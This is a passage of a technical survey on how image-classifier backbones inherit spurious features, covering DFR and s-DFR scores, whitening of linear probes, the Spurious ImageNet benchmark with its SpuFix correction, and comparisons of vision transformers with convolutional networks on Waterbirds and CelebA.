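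Fine-tuning choices affect DFR scores much less than ERM scores. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. The ERM scores ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, and the DFR scores from 88.0% to 93.1%. The best setting can also differ between the two scores. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that using no weight decay gave the lowest ERM score, about 5 points below the best, but the highest DFR score.

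DFR uses only the features that reach the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard important attributes before then. It reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks from retraining the classifier on features selected from all layers. A low DFR score may therefore understate what a backbone encodes, but it is still a fair guide for someone who will use only the last layer's features.

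### Predicting the spurious feature

Izmailov and colleagues also ran a variant of DFR, called s-DFR, in which the logistic regression predicts the spurious feature: the background instead of the bird, or gender instead of hair colour. The score is the worst-group accuracy of that prediction, which measures how easily a linear classifier can read the spurious feature from the backbone's features.

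A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds without data augmentation had an s-DFR score of 91.4%. The standard fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an ordinary DFR score of 91.1%, so bird and background were about equally easy to read from the features. The standard model's worst-group accuracy under ERM was only 68.9%. A high s-DFR score shows only that a classifier could rely on the background.

Fine-tuning does not always make the spurious feature easier to predict from a model's features, even though the spurious feature helps to predict the training labels. Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent change on Waterbirds. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many models after fine-tuning, although it correlates with hair colour in the training data.

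The s-DFR score is most useful alongside the ordinary DFR score. If two backbones separate the classes equally well, the one with the lower s-DFR score gives the last layer less spurious information to use and will probably rely less on the spurious feature under ERM. Small differences mean little, though. Izmailov and colleagues trained one model with random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle in each training image. They suggested that this encourages a focus on the background because the rectangle can hide the whole bird. The model's s-DFR score was 91.8%, only 0.4 points above that of the model without augmentation, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs.

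### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Comparing DFR scores before and after fine-tuning shows how much of the core feature a backbone learned in pretraining and how much it learned from the downstream data. The CelebA scores for the ResNet-50 are from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the rest from Izmailov and colleagues. The last row compares the best frozen model with the best fine-tuned one.

| Backbone | Benchmark | DFR WGA, frozen | DFR WGA, fine-tuned |
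|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | Waterbirds | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | Waterbirds | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | CelebA | 73.1% | 88.3% |
| Best model tested (ConvNeXt XLarge frozen, ConvNeXt Large fine-tuned) | CelebA | 88.3% | 92.2% |

On Waterbirds, most models improved little or not at all with fine-tuning. The ConvNeXt's gain of 0.3 points is well within sampling error. If the Waterbirds test set has the same proportions as the validation set, about 640 of its 5,794 images show waterbirds on land, and the standard error at 94% accuracy is 0.9 points. The ResNet-50's gain of 4.7 points may be slightly overstated, because Izmailov and colleagues report an average of 91.1% over three runs elsewhere in the same paper.

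Almost everything DFR measures on Waterbirds is therefore inherited. On CelebA, every model improved with fine-tuning, and the ResNet-50 gained 15 points. ImageNet has no hair-colour classes, and CelebA has 162,770 training images, compared with 4,795 in Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each dataset and then applied DFR. WGA was 85.0% on CelebA, 3.3 points below the pretrained and fine-tuned model, but 53.9% on Waterbirds, 39 points below.

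Fine-tuning also narrows the gaps between backbones. The ConvNeXt Large leads the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by 5.8 points when both are frozen and by 1.4 points after fine-tuning. On CelebA, the best model's lead over the ResNet-50 shrinks from about 15 points to about 4. Comparing frozen backbones can therefore exaggerate how much a stronger backbone helps someone who has plenty of downstream data and intends to fine-tune.

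These scores measure inheritance of the core feature. They provide little evidence of whether a classifier also inherits a preference for the background, because DFR fits the last layer to data in which the background doesn't predict the class. Testing for an inherited preference requires zero-shot classification or cues that are absent from the downstream data, as in Salman and colleagues' tennis-ball and chain-link experiments.

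Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on each dataset with the same training settings, which they acknowledge were a poor choice for some vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). Some of the models that gained nothing from fine-tuning might have benefited with a better learning rate.

### An upper bound for linear probes

A linear probe's score on the skewed training set is easier to interpret next to the score the same features could reach without the skew. Darbinyan and colleagues estimated this ceiling from the balanced Waterbirds test set. They split it into five parts, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested on each part, then averaged the five worst-group accuracies.

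The 82.9% for the ResNet-50 comes from this setup, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Darbinyan and colleagues call it an upper bound, but it applies only to probes trained in their way. In the two papers that tested the frozen ResNet-50 with DFR, it scored 88.2% and 88.7%, more than 5 points higher, with the last layer trained on only 532 images. Two likely reasons are that Darbinyan and colleagues used no penalty on the weights and that DFR balances the classes as well as the backgrounds. The exact pretrained weights may also have differed.

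Darbinyan and colleagues studied two other frozen backbones, a RegNetY (a convolutional network) pretrained with SWAG and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and a self-supervised DINOv2 vision transformer. The RegNetY produces 7,392 features per image, more than the 4,795 training images, so many different linear classifiers can usually fit the training labels perfectly, and the optimization algorithm determines which one is found. They used L-BFGS throughout and warn that stochastic gradient descent can find very different solutions, some with higher worst-group accuracy, especially if training stops early.

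The three backbones also differ in how they represent the background. Darbinyan and colleagues scored each feature by how much more it responded to bird pixels than to background pixels, then trained probes on only the highest-scoring features. Keeping 100 features raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The RegNetY also improved, but DINOv2 got worse, probably because its individual features mix bird and background. A test that deletes background features before fitting the probe would therefore favour the convolutional networks over DINOv2.

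### Whitening the features

Simply rescaling the features can change a probe's WGA by more than 20 points. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, compared three kinds of preprocessing: none, standardization and whitening. Standardization gives every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but leaves the correlations between features in place. Whitening removes those as well. If the features $x$ have mean $\bar{x}$ and covariance matrix $U \Lambda U^\top$, the whitened features are

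$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

and every direction in the new space has the same variance. This affects the probe because a linear classifier can use a high-variance direction with only small weights, which makes such directions cheap under the usual penalty, and spurious features often lie along them.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization. Standardization, a routine step in many probing scripts, therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing. Whitening also significantly improved results on CelebA, but not on the text benchmark MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may sometimes need it to judge whether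 two sentences contradict each other.

For these probes, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned each backbone on the benchmark before freezing it and extracting the features. Whitening may have a larger or smaller benefit without this fine-tuning, but a result from Darbinyan and colleagues suggests that it would help at least somewhat. When they kept only the 20 highest-variance directions of a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50, WGA on Waterbirds fell from 60.2% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The background seems to be prominent in those directions even before fine-tuning.

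Results from Holstege and colleagues imply that a ranking of backbones by linear probe depends partly on preprocessing, although they did not set out to rank backbones. On CelebA, whitening clearly beat standardization with the ResNet-50, but the two did about equally well with a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, so switching between them would change the gap between these backbones. On Waterbirds, the effect of this preprocessing choice is several times larger than the 5.8-point difference in frozen DFR scores between the ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt Large.

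Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, although not significantly on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is hard to compare with earlier DFR scores because Holstege and colleagues used a different validation set. Theirs has the same skew as the training set, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133. A balanced subset then has only 52 images instead of 532, so preprocessing may matter more.

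### A test protocol

Most of these differences are avoidable if the experimenter fixes the following before comparing backbones:

1. Use the same head for every backbone. This includes the preprocessing, the penalty, the optimization algorithm and the data for the last layer. For linear probes, it is worth reporting results with and without whitening, since a ranking that holds under both is more convincing. The exact pretrained weights also need a name: the ConvNeXt Large above reached 94.3% on Waterbirds after fine-tuning and DFR, but a version with additional ImageNet-1k training before the fine-tuning reached 97.2%.
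2. Give every backbone the same tuning budget, such as the same grid of learning rates and weight decays. Using identical settings for all of them looks fair but favours the backbones that those settings happen to suit. For the penalty on a linear probe, a wide grid costs little. Holstege and colleagues tried 24 values for each kind of preprocessing.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, including any fine-tuning, and report the mean and the spread. For one set of training settings on CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues found a standard deviation of 8.7 points in ERM scores over three runs, and 1.4 points after DFR. A frozen backbone gives the same features every time, so there the experimenter can resample the training images instead, as Darbinyan and colleagues did five times.
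4. State how the final settings were chosen, and on which validation images.

The selection rule needs particular care because choosing settings by validation WGA requires group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature rely on such labels for tuning, including those that don't use them in training. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining the last layer can work well with no group labels except those used for model selection. An ERM score from a model selected by validation WGA is therefore too optimistic for someone who has no group labels.

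Holstege and colleagues tuned their ordinary probes by class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which requires only class labels. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each class appear on the "wrong" background, so selecting by this accuracy still favors settings that reduce reliance on the background. A validation set with the same skew as the training set removes this advantage and is closer to what most practitioners have. But it is a poor basis for selection by WGA, because it has only 13 waterbirds on land, and a single image changes that group's accuracy by 7.7 points.

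## Testing ImageNet classifiers with Spurious ImageNet

Spurious ImageNet tests published ImageNet classifiers as they are, so it requires no downstream training or text prompts. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues built it in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022; peer-reviewed version 2023) by collecting 7,500 photographs that show a cue for an ImageNet class without the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. They scored 77 classifiers on how well each could tell these photographs from real pictures of the class.

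### Finding the spurious features

ImageNet has no labels for bird feeders or other cues, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for them inside a trained network. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which is a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. For an image $x$, it produces 2,048 features $\phi(x)$. The last layer multiplies these by the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ and adds them up, along with a constant $b_k$, to get the logit $f_k(x)$, the raw score for that class. Write

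$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

for the features after weighting but before summing, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of $\psi_k(x)$ is then one feature's contribution to the logit.

For every class, Neuhaus and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on $\psi_k$ over the training images of that class. This gives orthogonal directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the class average and $c_l$ the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is

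$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = c_l \, v_l^\top \left(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\right)$$

and the logit is exactly the sum of these contributions plus $\bar f_k$, the average logit over the same training images:

$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

A component often corresponds to a recognizable subset of the training images. For hummingbirds, one component responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images.

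To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to maximize $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, within a fixed limit on how much the image could change. This produces recognizable shapes when the network is robust, but would produce meaningless noise with an ordinary network. They did this for the 128 highest-variance components of each class and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.

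A human labeller then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps of the regions that drove the component. The labeller marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000, and produced 337 spurious components. After a second labeller checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

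### Collecting the photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of these features, each from a different class, such as graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus and other plants for koalas, and the US flag for flagpoles. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and worked through the top results. They kept a photograph only if two labellers agreed that it showed the spurious feature but not the class object, and if at least two of four classifiers still assigned it to the class. The four classifiers were the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. The dataset has 75 photographs for each feature.

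Some of the photographs contain an object from a different ImageNet class. For example, some show bees on a feeder, and the feeder can be a strong enough cue that a classifier predicts "hummingbird" instead of "bee". Water jets appear in ImageNet pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

### The spurious score

The spurious score compares the 75 photographs for a class with the real pictures of that class in the ImageNet validation set. Write $T_k$ for the real pictures, $U_k$ for the photographs that show only the cue, and $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The area under the curve (AUC) for the class is the share of pairs in which the real picture gets the higher probability, with ties counted as half:

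$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{|T_k|\,|U_k|} \sum_{x \in T_k} \sum_{x' \in U_k} \mathbf{1}\left[p_k(x) > p_k(x')\right]$$

The spurious score is the average of $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ over the 100 classes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that cannot tell a hummingbird from an empty feeder gets 0.5 for the hummingbird class. The AUC can also fall below 0.5. The robust ResNet-50 has an AUC of 0.279 for flagpoles, so it usually assigns a higher flagpole probability to an image of a flag without a pole than to an image of a real flagpole.

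Spurious ImageNet measures whether a classifier detects an object that isn't there, whereas worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds measures whether it still recognizes a waterbird when the background is wrong. A classifier that recognizes hummingbirds in any setting but also labels every feeder a hummingbird would do well on a WGA benchmark and badly on Spurious ImageNet. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) accordingly describes Spurious ImageNet as a benchmark for hallucinations in classifiers.

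The score also doesn't reflect the classifier's final decisions. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k (another name for ImageNet-22k) has an AUC of 0.93 for the class "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it classifies more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. The AUC is high because the model is slightly less confident about these photographs than about real quills. Anyone who cares about wrong predictions should therefore also report the share of photographs assigned to the class.

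Averaging over classes hides the worst failures, which WGA is designed to expose. For the class "puck", the same kind of strong classifier can have an AUC of 0.69 and label all 75 photographs as pucks. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that such models never learned what a puck looks like, because it is tiny or invisible in most hockey pictures. Low confidence on the real pictures also lowers the AUC, so a poor score may partly reflect difficulty recognizing the object.

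The mean AUC is more precise than WGA. With the usual 50 validation pictures per class, an AUC of 0.85 for a single class has a standard error of about 0.04 by a standard approximation. The average over 100 classes has a standard error of about 0.004, so a difference of 0.02 between two models is unlikely to come from the choice of photographs. It could still come from the choice of the 100 features, or from chance in training, since each result is for a single published model.

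### Scores by pretraining data

The table shows selected results. Every model in it ends in a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. The last column gives the score after SpuFix, a correction explained below.

| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious score | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k only | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k only | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
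| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k only | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k only | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k only | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
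| EfficientNet-B5, Noisy Student | JFT-300M | 86.1% | 0.924 | 0.924 |

ImageNet-21k pretraining raised ConvNeXt-L's score by 0.107 and ViT-B/16's by 0.067. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain these gains. VOLO-D5, a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k, has almost the same accuracy as the ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pretraining, but its score is 0.028 lower.

Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the benefit of ImageNet-21k pretraining to its extra classes. Flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus each have their own class in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a flag from a flagpole. If this is right, the benefit should shrink when fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removes the extra classes, and for most models it does. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 with its original ImageNet-21k classifier and 0.910 after fine-tuning, and the best model overall, BEiTv2-L, fell from 0.951 to 0.921.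 Some of the fall may be due to the change of classifier rather than the backbone's features, because the probability that the original classifier could give to "flag" has to go to one or more of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes after fine-tuning.

Two groups of results fit this explanation less well. The Swin transformers scored 0.808 and 0.820 with their ImageNet-21k classifiers and improved to 0.877 and 0.898 after fine-tuning, although Neuhaus and colleagues list them among the models that got worse. The EfficientNet-B5 in the table was trained on JFT-300M images with the Noisy Student method, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet labels further images. Its labels therefore had no separate class for feeders or flags, yet it has the highest score of any model with an ImageNet-1k classifier. Training on more varied images of the 1,000 classes probably helps too.

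However, more pretraining data does not always improve the score. A ResNet-50 also trained on a billion Instagram images scored 0.850, almost the same as the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k alone. ConvNeXt-L scored lower with CLIP pretraining on two billion image-text pairs than with ImageNet-21k pretraining, although the CLIP-pretrained model was more accurate.

Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear advantage for transformers over convolutional networks. They took nearly all the models from a public library, where each comes with its own training recipe, so most of the models differ in several ways at once. Differences in training may well explain why the ResNet-101 scored 0.103 below the smaller and less accurate ResNet-50. Input resolution also matters. In the three cases where the full results list a backbone at two resolutions, the higher resolution scored 0.019 to 0.024 better, a larger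 gap than many of those between architectures.

### SpuFix

Because the logit is a sum of components, it is possible to remove the spurious ones without retraining. Let $\mathcal{S}_k$ be the set of components of class $k$ that the labellers marked as spurious. SpuFix replaces the logit with

$$g_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l \notin \mathcal{S}_k} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \min\left(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\right)$$

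A feeder can then no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". Taking the minimum with zero keeps negative contributions, since these have a different meaning.

Other networks have other features, so the components need translating. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction $b$ in the other network's weighted features $\tilde\psi_k$ that has the largest covariance with $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ over the training images of the class:

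$$b_l^{(k)} = \arg\max_{\lVert b \rVert_2 = 1} \mathrm{Cov}\left(b^\top \tilde\psi_k(x),\; \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\right)$$

SpuFix has a closed-form solution and requires no new labels. Because the directions for one class may overlap, it first uses a least-squares fit to divide the image's features among them. It then subtracts each direction's contribution to the logit if that contribution is positive.

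SpuFix raised the robust ResNet-50's score by 0.133 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. The AUC improved in 95 of the 100 classes, and for bookshops, where the cue is a storefront, it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that some of the lost accuracy was undeserved to begin with, because objects like the puck are often outside the cropped test picture.

On stronger networks the gains are much smaller. ConvNeXt-L gained 0.016 and ViT-B/16 gained 0.009, each about a seventh of what the network gained from ImageNet-21k pretraining. The robust ResNet-50 has no counterpart with ImageNet-21k pretraining, so its gain of 0.133 can't be compared with a pretraining gain. SpuFix takes its components from this network. A second robust ResNet-50, from another research group, still gained 0.113 with translated components, so the large gains are more likely due to low starting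 scores and the two networks' similar features than to the components' origin.

SpuFix adds almost no overhead and can be combined with better pretraining. It raised VOLO-D5's score to 0.907, close to that of the ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k. However, it added only 0.003 to that ConvNeXt-L's score.

These gains have limited relevance to choosing a backbone, for two reasons. All 100 features in the benchmark are among the 322 that SpuFix was designed to remove, so the score doesn't measure reliance on cues that the labellers missed. SpuFix also changes only the logits of ImageNet classes, so an engineer who discards the ImageNet classifier and trains a new last layer for another task loses the correction but keeps any improvement that pretraining made to the features.

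### Possible bias from the filter

Requiring two of four classifiers to be wrong may bias the results against those classifiers and their relatives, much as CounterAnimal's selection with a CLIP model probably biased its results against CLIP. The requirement guarantees that the four, on average, wrongly assign at least half of the photographs to the class, while other models have no such minimum. The robust ResNet-50 is at a further disadvantage because its components also determined the features and the ranking of the photographs.

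The concern has some precedent in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which found signs that language-model test examples collected to fool one model hurt that model disproportionately. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides a small direct check by running four classifiers on the photographs for six classes. The robust ResNet-50 assigned 83.8% of them to the class on average, compared with 65.3% and 69.3% for two ordinary ResNet-50s and 58.0% for a ViT-B/16. But the robust network is also by far the least accurate of the four on ImageNet, so the filter may not be the cause. On fireboats and koalas, it did no worse than the ordinary ResNet-50s.

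The full results show a more worrying pattern among the 23 non-robust models trained only on ImageNet-1k. The eleven from the ResNeXt, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt families, which supplied the other three classifiers for the filter, scored between 0.779 and 0.834. The remaining twelve, except the ResNet-101, scored between 0.845 and 0.882. Accuracy can't explain this, since the ViT-B/16 scores higher than the best-scoring EfficientNet, a B7, despite being 3.8 points less accurate.

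This would be a problem for the headline comparison, because the filter may have lowered the starting point of ConvNeXt. There are ten backbones for which Neuhaus and colleagues report scores both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining:

| Backbone | ImageNet-1k only | With ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.090 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.107 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.059 |
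| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.845 | 0.905 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.867 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.042 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | −0.006 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.863 | 0.895 | 0.032 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.067 |

The two ConvNeXt models gained the most, about 0.10 on average. The other eight gained 0.044 on average, and DeiT3-S gained nothing. The typical gain from ImageNet-21k pretraining is therefore probably closer to 0.05 than to 0.107. That is still several times the 0.009 to 0.016 that SpuFix added to most of the same backbones without that pretraining.

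The pattern could come at least partly from newer training recipes rather than from bias from the filter. EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B were used in the filter, but they scored about the same as larger models from their families that weren't. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNetV2 are close successors of two of the filter's model families, and their scores don't seem to be worse for it.

To check for an artefact of the filter in a different way, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using a classifier to select them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled 6 of the feeders as hummingbirds, 8 of the buildings as gondolas and 7 of the flags as flagpoles. SpuFix reduced these counts to 3, 4 and 0. So the reliance is real, and SpuFix reduces it on photographs that no network selected. But thirty photographs and one network are too few to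 show whether the ranking of backbones is fair.

The benchmark can miss weaknesses specific to transformers because its features come from the components of a ResNet-50, which would not include a cue that only transformers learn. The search method also affects which features are found. An earlier search of ImageNet by Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) avoids the search for web photographs by digitally removing the object from ImageNet pictures. It selects classes that a ConvNeXt-Base still recognizes, such as snorkel and volleyball, so its choice of classes also depends on a single network.

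### Newer models

The published scores stop at models from early 2023 and include none for DINOv2, SigLIP or their successors. Later work has instead used the 100 classes to test multimodal models, which answer questions about images. *DASH* searched the web for images that cause hallucinations of 380 kinds of object, including these 100 classes.

*SpurLens* used Spurious ImageNet to test three multimodal models by asking whether the missing object was in each image. The models wrongly answered yes for 9.5% to 12.5% of the images with a strong spurious cue and for 1.2% to 2.2% of those without one. These rates are far below those of ImageNet classifiers, but a multimodal model can answer no, while an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes even if none fits. Telling the models to avoid misleading background cues led to more errors, roughly doubling LLaVA's rate to 24.6%.

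The problem persists in Qwen3.5, a model from 2026. It wrongly reported an object in 18.8% of ordinary ImageNet images that contained a spurious cue but not the object, and in 1.9% of those that contained neither. The older Qwen2-VL had rates of 12.1% and 0.5%, but *SpurLens* cautions against using its results to rank models, so these figures are not evidence that the newer model is worse.

Computing a spurious score for a backbone such as DINOv3 requires first adding a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, usually a linear probe, and training it the same way for every backbone in the comparison. Given the doubts about the filter, it would also be worth checking that the ranking holds on a few hundred new photographs of the same cues, collected without using a classifier.

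## Comparing architectures

Most studies that compare architectures test whether vision transformers rely less on spurious features than convolutional networks do. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) represents each square patch of the image as a vector called a token. In a step called self-attention, every token can draw on every other, however far apart the patches are. Early results favoured transformers, but in later comparisons the two families overlap, and networks within one family can differ by more than 15 points.

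### Evidence for transformers

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared three ViT models with three BiT models, which are convolutional networks based on ResNet. They fine-tuned each with ERM, once after pretraining on ImageNet-22k and once after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, which has about a tenth as many images. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k were DeiT models, which have ViT's architecture but a different training recipe. In the model names below, B, S and Ti stand for base, small and tiny, and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

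| Architecture | Parameters | Waterbirds WGA, ImageNet-22k | Waterbirds WGA, ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 or DeiT-B/16 | 86.1M | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| ViT-S/16 or DeiT-S/16 | 21.8M | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT-Ti/16 or DeiT-Ti/16 | 5.6M | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211M | 80.5% | 60.3% |
| BiT-R101x1 | 42.5M | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 23.5M | 75.1% | 63.5% |

The small transformer and BiT-R50x1 are close in size. The transformer scored 10 points higher than BiT-R50x1 with ImageNet-22k pretraining, but 17 points lower with ImageNet-1k pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues therefore limit their claim to transformers with large-scale pretraining.

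They also tested reliance on the background directly by pasting each bird onto both a water scene and a land scene. When ViT-B/16 was right about one version, it gave the same answer for the other version 93.9% of the time. BiT-R50x3 did so 92.9% of the time, a gap of 1 point, compared with almost 9 points in WGA. However, the test used 11,788 pairs, the number of birds in the training, validation and test sets combined, so it probably included birds from the training set. That would make every model look more consistent and narrow the gaps.

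Transformers had a larger advantage on scenes with no bird. Ghosal and colleagues measured how well a confidence score separated normal test images from empty land and water scenes. The AUC was 0.91 for ViT-B/16 and 0.59 for BiT-R50x3, where 0.5 is chance. Even ViT-Ti/16, which had the lowest WGA of the six models with ImageNet-22k pretraining, had a higher AUC than every BiT.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to self-attention. They traced how much each patch of an image drew on every other patch, and found that all patches drew most on the same few, which showed the bird's beak, claws or feathers. They then blocked attention between patches more than a set distance apart. WGA fell steadily as they tightened the limit, and at the tightest setting the model misclassified every waterbird on land.

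This explanation is less convincing than the accuracy results. The experiment limited attention only at test time, in a network trained without the limit, so the drop may just show that the change disrupted the network. The attention maps also come from a few example images, and a BiT has no attention maps to compare them with.

Differences in fine-tuning may account for some of the transformers' lead. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers for 1,000 or 2,000 steps and the BiT models for 500, with different learning rates. They found that ViT-S/16 kept improving on the rare groups until about epoch 50, long after its average accuracy had levelled off. The BiT models' 500 steps amounted to about 53 epochs. By then they had already fitted every training image, so it is unclear whether more steps would have helped.

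### The 78-model comparison

Izmailov and colleagues examined the same question with a much wider range of networks and trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. The convolutional networks included AlexNet, VGG, several ResNets, DenseNet and ConvNeXt, a modernized design from 2022. The transformers included ViT, DeiT and BEiT models. Some models were pretrained on ImageNet-1k and others on ImageNet-22k, and a few had self-supervised pretraining.

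A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and trained further on ImageNet-1k reached a WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds under ERM. Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scored 0.4 points higher, a difference well within the standard error of about 1.2 points for a single score. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks across their models.

ConvNeXt Large shows that a convolutional network can match the transformer ViT-B/16, but it has more than twice as many parameters. It is close in size to BiT-R50x3, which scored 80.5%, yet the gap between these two convolutional networks is about as large as the gap between ViT-B/16 and BiT-R50x3. The original result may therefore reflect BiT's design and training more than convolution in general.

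The finding of no qualitative difference also comes from scatter plots of models that differ in size, data and objective as well as architecture. It rules out a large, consistent advantage for one family, but a gap of a few points could easily go unnoticed, especially since the shared training settings worked poorly for some transformers.

### Why the CelebA results differ

The two papers report very different WGAs on CelebA, mainly because they use the same photographs for different tasks. Izmailov and colleagues used the standard blond-hair task, and the best of the 78 models under ERM reached 51%. Ghosal and colleagues used grey hair instead and report 94.1% for ViT-B/16.

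| | Ghosal and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Class to detect | Grey hair | Blond hair |
| Training images of that class | 4,010 | 24,267 |
| Rarer gender within the class | 802 women (20%) | 1,387 men (6%) |
| Image width in pixels | 384 for transformers | 224 |
| WGA of a ResNet-50 or BiT-R50x1, ImageNet-1k | 90.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest WGA under ERM | 94.1% | 51% |

The transformer architecture can't explain the gap. The 78 models include base-sized ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-22k, and none of them scored above 51% on blond hair. A BiT-R50x1, close to an ordinary ResNet-50, reached 90.9% on grey hair with only ImageNet-1k pretraining. The gap of more than 40 points therefore appears in both transformers and ResNets.

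Grey hair is probably the easier task for ordinary training because exceptions make up 20% of the class instead of 6%. The classes may also be more balanced. The proportions that Ghosal and colleagues report imply a training set of about 8,020 images, half of them showing grey hair, whereas blond people make up 15% of the standard training set.

Model selection is a less likely cause. Izmailov and colleagues did not tune their ERM models for WGA, and Ghosal and colleagues list a fixed recipe for each family. Neither team balanced the groups during ERM training beyond the balance already in its dataset. But the recipes and image sizes differ, and neither team ran the other's task, so their results can't show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap.

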